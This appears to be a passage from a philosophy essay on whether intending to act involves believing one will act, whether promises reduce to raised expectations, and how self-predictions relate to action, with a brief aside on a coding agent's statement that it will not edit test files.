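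His reason is that "I am doing it" is true in a wide range of circumstances. Someone reading a newspaper on the sofa may be making bread, because the dough is rising. A pilot can be flying to Nepal even if she will make an error on the way and crash. A belief about what one is doing is therefore fairly safe from being false. A belief about what one will do is not safe in this way, because one may forget, dither or change one's mind. Levy allows that someone on the way to the cafeteria may know she will have soup, but not that someone knows she will visit a certain café when she is next in Paris.

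This weakens the argument from knowledge, but it doesn't show that someone can intend to do something without believing they will do it. Nadia could believe she will visit the café even if her belief is too precarious to count as knowledge. Levy claims only that nobody has given a good reason to accept cognitivism, and he recommends suspending judgement.

### The carbon copier and the bookshop

Two well-known cases seem to show that people can intend to do something without believing that they are doing it or will do it. Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies at once. The man doubts that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, so he does not believe that he is making ten copies. If all ten come out, he both intended to make them and made them intentionally. Bratman imagined intending to stop at a bookshop on his way home, while knowing that on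 his bike he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and ride straight past. If he thought about whether he was going to stop, he would have no opinion.

Harman and Velleman answer that in cases like these people intend only to try. This fits the copier better than the cyclist. Richard Holton points out that nothing prevents the cyclist from stopping at the bookshop, so he has nothing to struggle against. And if he rides past without thinking, he will not have tried to stop either, so he has as much reason to doubt that he will try as to doubt that he will stop. Even for the copier, the answer oddly implies that if he tries and only six copies come out, he has done everything he intended.

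Some philosophers, including Michael Thompson, think the copier does know that he is making ten copies, because he is in the middle of making them, just as the pilot is flying to Nepal. On their view, he need not be sure that his first attempt will succeed. This is plausible if he means to check the sheets and press again. It is less plausible if he has only one chance, and it is hard to extend to the cyclist, who has not begun to stop at the bookshop.

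Setiya argues for a weaker connection between intention and belief. He describes a man recovering from paralysis who is not sure whether he can clench his fist yet. The man tries with his hand anaesthetised and behind his back, and succeeds. He seems to have clenched his fist intentionally without believing that he was doing so. Setiya concludes that forming an intention to do something may only make a person more confident that he will do it. Levy replies that this gives up what made cognitivism attractive. If Nadia were only slightly more confident that she would bake the cake, she would not necessarily contradict herself by making no plans to buy eggs.

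Marušić and Schwenkler keep the belief and change what it is about. They distinguish weak intentions from incomplete ones. Annie weakly intends to go to a party if she might decide to watch Netflix instead, and her belief that she will go is equally weak. An incomplete intention can be as firm as any other, but it has unstated conditions. Following Luca Ferrero, they write its full structure as

*x* intends to [PRE *P*₁, *P*₂, … *P*ₘ] (φ IF *C*₁, *C*₂, … *C*ₙ).

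Here φ is the action. Each *P* is a precondition, such as the party taking place, without which the person cannot carry out the intention. Each *C* is a restrictive condition, such as not having the flu, without which she would choose to do something else. The cyclist's precondition is that he doesn't slip into automatic pilot. On this analysis, his intention is his firm belief that he will stop at the bookshop provided that condition holds. On the same analysis, a basketball player at the free-throw line intends, and believes, that he will score provided he doesn't shoot wrongly.

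The player's belief comes close to the belief that he will score unless he misses. A failed condition is also a problem for the analysis. Suppose the cyclist forgets to stop and rides home. He believed only that he would stop if he did not lapse, and forgetting does not make that belief false. But he would naturally say that he had failed to do what he intended, and he would be annoyed with himself. If his intention covered only the times he remembered, it is hard to see what he failed to do.

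### Saying "I will probably go"

Lennertz approaches the same problem through ordinary speech. On Sunday, when she is free, Nadia tells Tom that she will go to the shop. On Friday, when she is busier, she says, "I will probably go to the shop today." She seems to express an intention on Friday too. If she then lends out the car she needs for the trip, Tom can protest just as he could on Sunday. But "probably" conveys high confidence, not outright belief.

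Lennertz finds two descriptions of the Friday case plausible and doesn't choose between them. Nadia may have an ordinary intention without believing that she will go, in which case even weak cognitivism is false. Or she may have a partial intention, which is to an ordinary intention roughly what being fairly confident is to believing. In that case, not everyone who intends to do something is committed to doing it.

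If Nadia never makes the trip, Tom seems to have less to complain about on Friday than on Sunday. A weaker kind of intention would explain this, but so would the weaker confidence she expressed. On the other hand, intentions do not seem to come in fine degrees as confidence does. If Nadia says there is a 75 per cent chance she'll go, it isn't clear that she has expressed an intention.

Marušić and Schwenkler might say that on Friday she expresses a conditional intention, such as to go if the shop stays open until nine. Lennertz accepts this for conversations in which she has mentioned the closing time. Otherwise, Tom can't tell which condition she has in mind, and he understands her without knowing. Lennertz also doesn't think it helps to call her intention weak. Almost anyone would reconsider almost any plan for a billion dollars, so if openness to temptation makes an intention weak, nearly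 all intentions are weak.

### Believing without evidence

Grice's complaint about licensed wishful thinking applies to any view on which people come to believe they will do something just by deciding to do it, without enough evidence beforehand. The philosopher Sarah Paul argues that such views leave out an inference. Nadia can infer from her decision to go that she will, but this inference is only as good as her evidence that she carries out her decisions.

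According to Harman and Velleman, someone can gain a belief and the evidence for it at the same time. Once Nadia has decided, she knows what she has decided and that she usually does what she decides to do, so her belief has support that it lacked a moment earlier. Critics such as Rae Langton think that this makes intention a kind of faith. Someone at the edge of a chasm might have no evidence that she can jump it, but know that believing she can would enable her to. She too would have evidence as soon as she believed, yet it is doubtful that she could form the belief rationally, or at all. And if Nadia had decided to stay at home, the same reasoning would have supported the belief that she would.

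Setiya answers that people do not need prior evidence for beliefs about actions they know how to perform. This deals with the chasm case, because the jumper does not know how to cross it. But as Levy notes, knowing how to do something does not protect anyone from forgetting to do it. Nadia knows how to walk to the shop, but that is no evidence that she will remember the eggs.

Marušić and Schwenkler deny that the belief should rest on evidence. In their example, a friend who wants to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. He thinks about the cost, whether he would enjoy it and whether he ought to go, and then answers her. If his belief were separate from his decision, he would be ignoring the evidence about how well he keeps his decisions, but if they are the same thing, he has just settled what he will do. They also reject the comparison with faith, because the jumper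 counts on her belief to make itself true, whereas Daniel is committed to making his belief true by going.

This reply is persuasive about the part of the future that is up to Daniel. Marušić and Schwenkler deal with things outside his control, such as the trains and his health, by adding conditions to what he believes. He needs little evidence to believe that he will be there if nothing stops him. But to decide whether to book a room for two, his friend needs some idea of how likely it is that something will stop him.

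### Clark's middle position

Clark agrees with the cognitivists that a person who intends to act believes she will, but he denies that the belief is part of the intention. He compares the intention to a planet, which must orbit a star to count as a planet, though the star is not part of it.

Clark has two reasons for distinguishing intention from belief. The first is that if someone intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic, her belief about where she would sleep was false, but it is odd to call her intention false. The second is an example of Paul's, based on Anna Karenina. Anna considers what her love affair is doing to her children and her reputation, and decides to end it. Anyone who knew how strong her passion was could tell that she would not even try. Clark thinks she believes, on practical grounds, that she will end the affair, but that she never intends to.

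On Clark's account, Anna doesn't intend to do it because she was never going to do it. He means "going to" as in "the pot of pasta was going to boil over until someone turned down the heat." An intention, for him, is a state of being headed towards an action in this way, but not every such state is an intention. A walker about to step on a snake she hasn't seen is going to step on it without intending to. To intend it, she would also need what Clark, following Velleman, calls a directive belief.

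Clark explains this with the fictional boxer Maggie Fitzgerald. If she looks at her record against an opponent and concludes that she will go down in the third round, her belief is receptive, because she is trying to find out what will happen. If a gambler offers her money to lose and she decides to go down in the third round, her belief is directive. She supports it with the advantages of losing, such as being able to pay for her mother's prescriptions, and this is Clark's answer to Paul's charge that such beliefs have no support. Clark also applies the distinction to Bratman's cyclist, who has a directive answer ("yes") to whether he will stop, but no receptive answer. This avoids the awkward preconditions, since the cyclist's directive belief is false if he forgets. The drawback is that he both believes he will stop and, in another way, has no opinion about it.

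Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, defends the stronger view. He agrees that people rarely call intentions false, but notes that they do say someone was mistaken in thinking she would do something. He then offers a case against Clark's "going to". Suppose you have decided to drive to the beach, but you don't know that the only bridge has long been closed. You intend to go, but somebody who knew about the bridge could not truthfully say that you were going to go, only that you thought you were. It seems that a person can intend to do something without really being headed towards doing it.

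Schwenkler says that Anna's belief was exactly as weak as her intention. Suppose she is tempted to buy expensive tickets for a trip with her lover, and realises that she isn't going to leave him. She has learned nothing new about the merits of the affair, so Schwenkler finds it more natural to say that she never firmly believed she would end it. Clark had anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that an unsure person would show her doubt, perhaps by anxiously asking a friend whether she was doing the right thing, but Anna shows none.

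The bridge is a serious problem for Clark, but Schwenkler's treatment of Anna depends on his requirement that a firm belief include a stable readiness to act on it in the face of temptation. If that readiness is part of believing, then strong cognitivists can say that a belief has everything an intention needs, but only because they have already counted the motivation as part of the belief. A follower of Bratman could accept much of this description and keep the word "belief" for states that answer to evidence. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that their disagreement with Bratman may be partly verbal, though they think this is because he is more of a cognitivist than he admits.

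### Whether a statement of intention would be a mere prediction

If strong cognitivism is true, then when Nadia says "I will go to the shop", she expresses a belief about the future, and her intention is just that belief. The belief differs from a prediction because it rests on her reasons for going rather than on evidence that she will go.

The difference appears when the reasons or the evidence change. Suppose Tom comes home with a dozen eggs. Nadia will probably stop believing that she is going to the shop, because the trip no longer has a point. If she had only been predicting that she would sleepwalk there, the eggs would not change her prediction. Now suppose Tom reminds her that she has fallen asleep on the last four Sunday afternoons and never got to the shop. If her belief were a forecast based on her habits, she would have to become less confident. But because she has decided to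 go, she can respond by setting an alarm.

Anscombe noticed a related difference in how people contradict each other. If a man says he is going to bed at midnight, a friend may answer, "You won't, for you never keep such resolutions." The friend is giving evidence against a forecast, and the man can accept it and still mean to go to bed at midnight. She would contradict his intention more directly by saying she is going to stop him.

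So even if strong cognitivism were right, a statement of intention would still differ from a mere prediction. Both would express beliefs, but the speaker would hold them on different grounds. Tom can still treat what Nadia says as evidence, and if he wants to know how likely the trip is, he should consider her record too. But he can also make the trip more likely by reminding her that guests are coming for breakfast, which would have no effect on where she went in her sleep.

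## Whether a promise is more than a raised expectation

If Nadia tells Tom that she has decided to go to the shop, he gains some evidence that she will go. If she promises to go, he can also complain if she doesn't. One explanation is that a promise raises a particularly firm expectation, which it is wrong to raise and then disappoint. If so, the obligation to keep a promise comes from a general duty to be careful with other people's beliefs about the future, and promising needs no special kind of obligation.

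### Scanlon's account of assurance

T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version of this explanation. In a passage quoted in van Roojen's *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, he claims that promising to come at ten and help has the same effect as saying that one will come and adding "Trust me." The speaker says she intends to come, and openly tries to convince the hearer of this because it matters to him. She also shows that she thinks it would be wrong not to come once he is convinced.

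The obligation itself comes from a moral rule that Scanlon calls Principle F. It has six conditions, which look like this in Nadia's case:

1. She deliberately leads Tom to expect that she will go to the shop unless he agrees to her not going.
2. She knows that he wants to be assured of this.
3. She is trying to give him that assurance, and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
4. Tom knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
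5. She means him to know, and knows that he does.
6. Tom knows that she knows and means this.

If all six hold, Nadia must go to the shop unless Tom lets her off or she has some special justification for not going.

The conditions explain several familiar features of promises. The eavesdropping neighbour has no claim on Nadia because she wasn't trying to assure him. An insincere promise still binds her because the first condition concerns what she leads Tom to expect, not what she intends. The second condition excludes threats. It also excludes unwelcome "promises", as Roth thinks any plausible theory must. If Nadia "promises" to practise the trumpet all night, she has no duty to play because Tom doesn't want that assurance.

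Scanlon separates assurance from practical reliance. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) describe his example of a guilty secret, in which a man asks you to promise not to tell a story that would embarrass him. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, so telling the story doesn't spoil any plans he made because of your promise, but it does take away an assurance he wanted. Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory is stricter about when breaking a promise wrongs someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, and thinks that breaking it wrongs the promisee only if he suffers a loss.

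Scanlon also recognises weaker duties about expectations, such as taking care not to mislead people who might lose out. Someone can often meet these duties by warning people in time that things have changed. Under the stricter Principle F, Nadia has to go to the shop and can't just ring Tom to say she isn't going. Scanlon thinks she cannot reasonably object, since she could have avoided the obligation by telling Tom she might change her mind.

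So even on this theory, a promise is more than a raised expectation. Nadia must raise the expectation deliberately and openly, in someone who wants it, and there must be a moral rule against disappointing such expectations. Scanlon reduces the duty to keep promises to a more general duty, not to a belief.

### The circularity objection

When Nadia promises to buy the eggs, Tom stops worrying about breakfast. His natural reason is that she now has an obligation to go, and she usually does what she is obliged to do. But on Scanlon's theory, she has that obligation only if Tom already expects her to go. Van Roojen quotes the version of this objection given by Wallace and Kolodny (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*. Applied to Nadia, it goes roughly as follows:

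1. For Principle F to assure Tom that Nadia will go, it must first oblige her to go.
2. It obliges her to go only if she has first led him to expect that she will.
3. She has led him to expect it only if he is already assured that she will go.
4. Something other than Principle F must therefore assure him first.

Scanlon replies by pointing to the separate steps in his analysis of promising. Nadia first declares an intention to go, which already gives Tom some reason to expect her. She then indicates that she would think it wrong to let him down, which makes him more confident. Scanlon calls this "a kind of moral multiplier effect".

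Van Roojen defends the reply by pointing out that nothing in Principle F requires one condition to hold before another, so all six can come to hold at once. He thinks the real worry is whether Tom's belief is justified. Tom seems to believe that Nadia will go because his believing it would oblige her to, which looks like wishful thinking. Van Roojen argues that this objection relies on too strict a view of what counts as a good reason for belief, since that view would also rule out other reasoning that nobody finds suspect.

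Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, doubts that the multiplier would have much effect. If Tom knows that Nadia is decent, he already expects her to consider his interests when deciding whether to change her plans, so he learns nothing new when she says that she takes his interests seriously. Among people who don't trust each other, there may be no initial expectation to multiply. David Hume thought that selfish people would not usually believe a bare declaration of intention. Scanlon's reply seems to work best when Tom trusts Nadia somewhat but isn't sure that she has noticed how much he is depending on her.

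Wallace and Kolodny think the initial assurance comes from the social practice of promising. In their view, saying "I promise" raises expectations only because people are generally disposed to keep promises and expect others to do so. On their hybrid theory, Nadia's duty to support this useful practice gives Tom a reason to expect the trip before Principle F applies. Once he expects it, she would also wrong him in particular, under Principle F, if she stayed at home.

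Van Roojen answers that the practice must have had a beginning. The first people to make promises had no practice to support, so on this theory they had no such duty and would have kept their promises only because they mistakenly thought they had one. Hume, however, thought that people first kept their agreements out of self-interest and only later came to see doing so as a moral matter. If he was right, the first promise-keepers needn't have been mistaken about having a duty.

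Roth avoids the circle by holding that Tom, in accepting the promise, intends and therefore expects Nadia to go. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Roth adds that expectations of this kind don't normally need evidence, so Tom can expect the trip without first having any. This view has the problems of cognitivism about intention, and the further problem that the trip isn't up to Tom, whereas it is at least largely up to Nadia when she decides to go.

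### Promises that nobody believes

Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, agrees that Scanlon can answer the charge of circularity, but objects that Scanlon's theory still wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. He proposes a modified version of the theory.

Promises that nobody believes are a problem of this kind. Scanlon himself describes a profligate friend who asks him for a loan and promises to repay it. The friend has broken so many promises that Scanlon doesn't expect repayment, but Scanlon accepts the promise to avoid humiliating him. The first condition of Principle F fails because the friend has not led Scanlon to expect repayment. Yet most people would say that the friend has made a promise and has to repay the loan.

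The loan complicates the example, because people who borrow money normally owe it back whether or not they promise. But suppose Nadia has forgotten the eggs so often that when she promises to get them, Tom accepts out of kindness and plans to have toast. If she forgets again, he won't be disappointed, but he still seems entitled to complain. It would be strange if she could escape the obligation by being so unreliable that he had stopped believing her.

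An expectation theorist could say that Nadia wrongs Tom by inviting him to expect the trip and then not going, whether or not he actually expects it. This may give the right answer, but it changes the theory, because Nadia's obligation would then come from what she did in promising, not from anything Tom believes.

Promises to people who have since died raise a similar problem. In a well-known example, two people are alone on a desert island, and one makes a promise to the other, who then dies. The survivor has nobody left to disappoint. Nick Leonard adds promises to small children and to people with severe cognitive limitations, who may be unable to form the relevant expectation. These cases are less decisive than Tom's, since people may feel they owe something to the dead and to children even without a promise.

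Owens describes a more unusual case, in which a promise makes the promised act less likely. Your colleague is happy to drive you home but hates being under an obligation. You both know that if you make him promise, he may resent it enough to drop the plan at the first small obstacle. If you insist and he promises, he is obliged to take you, but you are less confident that he will. This is a good objection to the multiplier effect, because the promise lowers the expectation it is supposed to strengthen. It is less damaging to Principle F itself, since you may still be confident enough to satisfy its conditions.

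### Expectations that bind nobody

A person can also raise a confident expectation without taking on any obligation to fulfil it. Owens imagines that you are hiring a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration on Saturday, and want to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. Your friend thinks the war is wrong but won't decide until he has read Saturday's newspapers. On Friday he tells you that he is unlikely to change his mind, so he predicts that he will come and thinks you should keep him a seat.

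Your friend has some duties to you because of this prediction. He mustn't deceive you, he must have reasonable grounds for what he says, and he should warn you if he discovers that he isn't coming. But if Saturday's newspapers persuade him that the war is justified after all, he doesn't have to come. If he had promised to come, a warning wouldn't be enough.

In another of Owens's cases, you will enjoy a party only if a certain acquaintance stays away, and you ask him to assure you that he will. He says he would love to go, but a vaccination is going to keep him in bed for two days. This may reassure you more than a promise would, since people break promises. But if he feels fine after the vaccination, he is free to go, though perhaps he should let you know.

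If Principle F covers every statement about what the speaker will do, it wrongly implies that the acquaintance has to stay at home. Scanlon says elsewhere that assertions create no such duty, so Owens takes the principle to apply only to statements of intention. Owens then asks why a theory based on expectations should distinguish statements of intention from predictions. In both cases, the hearer wants to be right about what will happen, and making a prediction come true need not be harder than carrying out an intention.

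Scanlon might point to the clause in Principle F that lets the promisee release the promisor, because the hearer of an ordinary prediction has no such power. Owens also has a case that answers this. Someone who finds it hard to stand up to you predicts that he will give in and come to your protest against chlorinated water for as long as you want him to. He then happens to meet an even more forceful supporter of chlorination and stays at home. His prediction depended on your wishes, but he doesn't seem to have broken any obligation to you.

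People can also state a firm intention and explicitly decline to promise. Your friend might say that he has decided to come to the demonstration, that you can rely on his coming even more than before, and that he still isn't promising. Scanlon treats the refusal to promise as a warning that stops Principle F from applying. But Owens points out that the friend is not asking you to lower your expectations. Refusing to promise lets him avoid the obligation without making his announcement any less informative. He couldn't avoid his duty to be honest in the same way. If he says he will come and adds "but don't count on it", he has weakened or withdrawn what he said.

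These examples are a more serious challenge to Scanlon than the circularity objection. Even if Tom can reasonably expect Nadia to keep her promise, that doesn't explain why she would be free to stay at home if his equally firm expectation were based on her prediction. The expectation theorist needs to explain what a declared intention adds besides more confidence.

### Promising as a social practice

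Hume and John Rawls look for the answer in the rules of a shared practice. Hume thought promises make no sense without a human convention. People care mostly about themselves and those close to them, so a farmer who helps a stranger with the harvest can't count on gratitude to bring help in return. Promising lets the two rely on each other. As the convention spreads and people see how useful it is, they come to disapprove of breaking promises.

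Rawls compares the rules of promising to those of baseball. A batter can hit a ball over a fence anywhere, but it is a home run only if people are playing baseball. Likewise, "I promise" has its effect because of a rule that someone who says it in the right circumstances must do what she said. Rawls adds a principle of fairness, on which people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just institution must do their part in it. If Nadia promises and then stays at home for no good reason, she is taking advantage of everyone who keeps the practice going.

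This explains why predictions and refused promises create no obligation to perform, since in neither case has the speaker made the move that the rule covers. It also helps explain how a promise that nobody believes can bind, because Nadia can make the move even if Tom expects her to forget. On this view, the obligation reduces to a duty of fairness together with facts about a social practice. Expectations matter as one of the benefits of the practice, but a particular promise can bind without creating any expectation.

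It is harder to explain why Nadia would wrong Tom in particular. If her fault is that she has taken unfair advantage of the practice, then everyone who supports it seems to have the same complaint as Tom. But she should apologise to Tom, and only he can forgive her. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014) tries to explain the promisee's claim from within the practice view by arguing that Rawls's followers focus too much on how people benefit from a practice and too little on how they contribute to it.

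Scanlon imagines two strangers from different societies on opposite sides of a river. Each one's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side, and they manage to promise to exchange them, although they share no practice of promising. Defenders of the practice view could reply that the strangers must already have similar customs to understand each other. But if the two can create an obligation just by making their intentions clear, a practice may make promising easier without being what makes promises binding.

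Shiffrin also resists basing promises on a duty to use a social practice properly. She thinks philosophers have underestimated how much people need promises in their closest relationships. When one partner promises the other to be home for dinner, it seems odd to say that the main reason for keeping the promise is to be fair to everyone else who makes promises.

### Promising as a power over one's obligations

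On the remaining views, a person can create an obligation simply by communicating her intention to create it. Hume thought this was as mysterious as transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread becomes the body of Christ during the Mass. Defenders call this ability a normative power and try to make it less mysterious by explaining why it is good for people to have it.

Joseph Raz thinks promising gives people more control over their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares promises to decisions, since both open up some options by closing others. Deciding to give a ball lets someone start on the invitations and the music. A promise lets other people plan around what the promiser will do. On Raz's account, if Nadia promises to go to the shop, the promise gives her a reason to go and another reason not to act on most of the considerations against going.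 If she feels a little tired, for example, she shouldn't weigh this against the promise as she might against an ordinary plan.

Shiffrin thinks that people need the power to make promises to have close relationships on terms of equal respect. Owens bases this power on what he calls an authority interest. He thinks people often want the right to decide what someone else will do, not just information about what that person will do.

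He illustrates the difference with a lift home. Suppose you tell a colleague that you will drive him home, and then learn that he is unfit and could do with the walk. If you had only stated an intention, you might reasonably change your mind. But if you promised, you gave him the right to decide, so you have to drive him if he still wants you to, even if his reasons are bad. He would not have gained that right by learning exactly where you were going from a dashboard camera.

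Someone can also have this authority without expecting to get what he wants. Owens compares him to a smoker who insists that whether he smokes is his own decision, though he doubts he could stick to a decision to stop. Similarly, Tom may value Nadia's promise because it shows that she respects his right to decide, even if he thinks she will probably fall asleep.

This theory explains why a warning doesn't discharge a promise. If Nadia could cancel the trip whenever she liked as long as she told Tom, the decision would still be hers. It also explains why nobody can promise by accident. Owens borrows a case in which a man thinks he is at a wedding rehearsal, with a former girlfriend standing in for his fiancée, but the ceremony is real. He says the right words to the former girlfriend, but he surely doesn't have to give up marrying his fiancée the next day. The lawyer Patrick Atiyah disagrees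 with the general principle and holds that a person makes a valid promise if others can reasonably take her to be binding herself.

*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* objects to the theory on the grounds that nobody can transfer authority to a promisee who has died. It also describes a man who borrows his brother's baseball glove and, to put his brother's mind at rest, promises to look after it. The man may foresee that he will have an obligation without intending to create one. The philosopher Thomas Pink adds that promisees usually care more about whether the promisor will act than about whether she is obliged to. Owens can accept much of this, because he is explaining why promising exists, not why people make each individual promise.

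A more basic question is why people's interest in having authority should give them any. Tom would benefit from authority over the shop's opening hours, but he has none. Normative-power theorists can answer that Nadia has authority over her own afternoon and chooses to give him some of it. But Owens (2024), in *Does a Promise Transfer a Right?*, argues that promising is not simply the transfer of a right, because even an improved version of that view fails to answer an objection of Hume's. He therefore needs the authority interest to justify the power to promise, and someone who doubts that it can may still find promises mysterious.

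*The Mental States First Theory of Promising* proposes to explain the obligation by the state of mind that a promise expresses. On this view, to promise is to express a resolution (an intention that is especially resistant to revision) on condition that the other person accepts. Anyone who publicly expresses a resolution must live up to it, even if she hasn't formed one. The theory can therefore account for Nadia's insincere promise, Tom's disbelief and the death of a promisee. But it isn't obvious why the demands of Nadia's resolution should become something she owes to Tom. The acceptance condition gives him a part in making the promise, but it doesn't by itself explain why he acquires a claim.

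Neither the resolution theory nor the normative-power theories reduce promises to expectations. The resolution theory derives the obligation from rules about a state of mind that a strong cognitivist would call a belief. Owens rejects reduction more firmly. He admits that nobody can describe the authority interest without using notions like "right" and "obligation", which will disappoint philosophers who hoped to explain promissory obligation in other terms. On the evidence of these cases, though, he better explains why Tom gains more from a promise than from an equally reliable prediction.

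### Promising what one will probably fail to do

People often promise things that many others have promised and failed to do. A couple promise at their wedding to stay together for life, although the wedding photographer may know that a good number of the marriages he photographs will end. Gava, in *Marušić on the conditions for promising and deciding*, sets out the principles behind the problem. Leaving aside a parallel one about decisions, the conflict is between three claims:

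1. If the evidence makes it likely that someone won't do something, she should not believe that she will do it.
2. A promise is sincere only if the person making it believes that she will keep it.
3. People can properly make promises that they are likely to break, including some of their most important ones.

If the bride believes that she will stay married, she goes against the evidence. If she doesn't believe it, her vow is insincere.

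Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, rejects the first claim for actions that are up to the person concerned. He thinks her reasons for doing something help determine whether it is rational for her to believe she will do it, so this belief can sometimes be rational even when it goes against the evidence. He and Schwenkler use the same idea to defend strong cognitivism.

The book review *From Outside of Ethics* explains Marušić's view with two cases. In one, you consider running a marathon, but have kept only 30 per cent of your past resolutions to exercise. In the other, you always keep such resolutions, but a lottery gives only 30 per cent of applicants a place in the race. Your chance of running is the same in both, but you can't affect the lottery, whereas it is up to you to keep training. Marušić thinks that if you treat your own perseverance as a matter of odds, you overlook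 your ability to choose. A bookmaker taking bets on whether you will run should still go by your record.

Marušić says people should take account of their weaknesses by considering how difficult a promise will be to keep, instead of how likely they are to break it. The reviewer doubts that this is enough. Professor Procrastinate, a well-known character in moral philosophy, has been asked to review a book and has a long history of missing deadlines. If he thinks only about the difficulty, he may decide to rely on willpower, because he values doing things that way. Thinking that he will probably fail is what gives him a decisive reason to block the internet on his computer. Marušić accepts that people should sometimes take an observer's view of themselves to plan for temptation, but he also claims that doing so denies their agency, and the reviewer finds these positions hard to reconcile.

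A more modest option is to promise only to try. Marušić objects with the case of a woman whose lover is leaving for a war and wants her to promise to wait. If promising to try requires her to resist temptation, the evidence suggests she will break that promise too. If it doesn't, she has hardly committed herself to anything.

D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, reply that promising to try is often the responsible thing to do. If your car frequently won't start, you should promise a friend only that you will try to collect him from the station, so he knows to plan for a taxi. A luger whose daughter begs her to promise an Olympic gold medal can promise to try while being completely committed to winning. A piano pupil may promise to try to practise for three hours a day because she has other things to do and knows her willpower is limited. She isn't fully committed, but her teacher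 has no right to demand that she be.

D'Cruz and Kalef concede that the departing soldier may want more than a promise to try. It is hard to tell whether someone has tried her hardest, so such a promise leaves room for excuses. But if the woman has no reason to think she will do better than most people in her position, they think it is wrong for her to invite him to rely on her. If she does have a reason, such as an unusually good plan for staying faithful, her promise doesn't go against the evidence. They hold her to a lower standard when she is only deciding to wait, because a decision doesn't normally invite anyone else to rely on it.

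Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, defends a similar answer for promises in general. She argues that it is always morally problematic to promise against the evidence. But even when many people have failed at something, or the promisor has failed at it before, her evidence often supports the belief that she will succeed this time. She may promise when it does, but not otherwise.

This seems right about when people should make promises, and it keeps the first two claims by restricting the third. Professor Procrastinate can't dismiss his record as a fact about other people, but before accepting the deadline he can block the internet and ask a colleague to check on his progress. This would give him better grounds for believing he will meet it, and the editor better grounds for believing him.

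Whether a promise binds is a separate question from whether making it was responsible. Suppose Nadia has fallen asleep on the last four Sunday afternoons, and promises Tom on Sunday morning that she will go to the shop. She does nothing to stay awake and sleeps until the shop closes. Tom can complain that she shouldn't have promised without setting an alarm. He can also complain that she broke her promise, even if he remembered the other Sundays and never expected her to go. An expectation theory explains the first complaint well, but the second is much easier to explain if her promise gave him a say over her afternoon. If she had promised only to try, and had set two alarms and slept through both, he would have neither complaint.

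## How a prediction of one's own action can be accurate without settling the action

If Nadia says "I will go to the shop" and then goes, what she said was true, even if she was only predicting that she would sleepwalk there. If this happens many times, Tom can reasonably expect her to go whenever she says she will. But unless he knows why her words match her trips, he can't tell when the two will stop matching.

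### Three ways for a statement to match an act

Sometimes one disposition causes both the statement and the act. Nadia often sleepwalks to the shop, so she expects to do it again and says so. If Tom had interrupted her before she could say it, she would still have sleepwalked there.

In other cases, the statement itself influences the act. Suppose Nadia hasn't made up her mind and says "I will go" just to end a conversation. An hour later, she realises that Tom will tease her if he finds her on the sofa, so she goes. If Tom had interrupted her before she said it this time, she would probably have stayed at home. Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations also help to bring about what they predict, although a person can have them without speaking.

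A statement can also express a decision that controls the act. Nadia decides to buy eggs, so she tells Tom, looks for her purse and keeps the car free. If someone interrupted her before she told Tom, she would still make the trip. Her decision is a disposition that causes both the statement and the act, as the sleepwalking is. But her decision would also lead her to take another route if the road were closed, and to stay at home if Tom turned up with a dozen eggs. The statement can influence the act too, since telling Tom makes it harder for her to back out.

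When a coding agent says it will not edit the test files and then leaves them alone, there are several possible explanations. Training may have made the model both likely to write such sentences and unlikely to edit tests. The sentence may affect the model's later choices because it stays in the input. Or the model may have settled on leaving the tests alone, and this may have both produced the sentence and guided the edits. Finding out which explanation is true of a particular model requires experiments.

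### When either statement would be accurate

Ola hates going back on what she has said. On Sunday mornings, she goes to the shop 90 per cent of the time when she says she will, and 10 per cent of the time when she says she won't. Suppose that what she says causes this difference, and that this Sunday she only wants to say something accurate. "I will" and "I won't" each have a 90 per cent chance of coming true, so she has to choose between them on some other basis, such as whether she needs eggs.

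The problem is worse if one prediction comes true more often than the other. If "I won't" were the more accurate, at 95 per cent, someone who cared only about accuracy would say it every Sunday, even with guests coming and no eggs in the flat.

The same problem arises if Ola announces a probability. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that she goes once she has announced that the chance is *p*. Her announcement is accurate if

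*p* = *f*(*p*).

Suppose her chances are as follows, and change evenly between these points:

| Chance of going that Ola announces | Her actual chance of going |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

The equation has three solutions, at 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The middle one is unstable. If Ola announces 55 per cent, her chance of going becomes 57.5 per cent, and if she keeps correcting her announcement to match, she ends up near 90. The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, squares the gap between the announced probability and the outcome (1 if she goes, 0 if she doesn't). Her average penalty would be 0.25 if she always announced 50 per cent, but 0.09 if she always announced either 10 or 90. Scoring well therefore gives her a reason to make a confident announcement, but no reason to prefer going to staying.

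For some people, no announcement would be accurate. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines someone who judges that she will probably stay in bed and treats this as a reason to get up. The more this reason persuades her, the less true her judgement becomes. In an extreme case, she gets up whenever she announces at least a 50 per cent chance of staying in bed, and stays there whenever she announces less. Then *p* = *f*(*p*) has no solution. This can happen only because *f* jumps at 50 per cent, since an *f* without jumps always has at least one solution.

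*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that a free agent's choice may sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. The example of the contrary person in bed doesn't establish this, because an observer who knew how she reacted to her own announcements could correctly predict what she would do, as long as he didn't show her the prediction.

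### What happens when the incentives change

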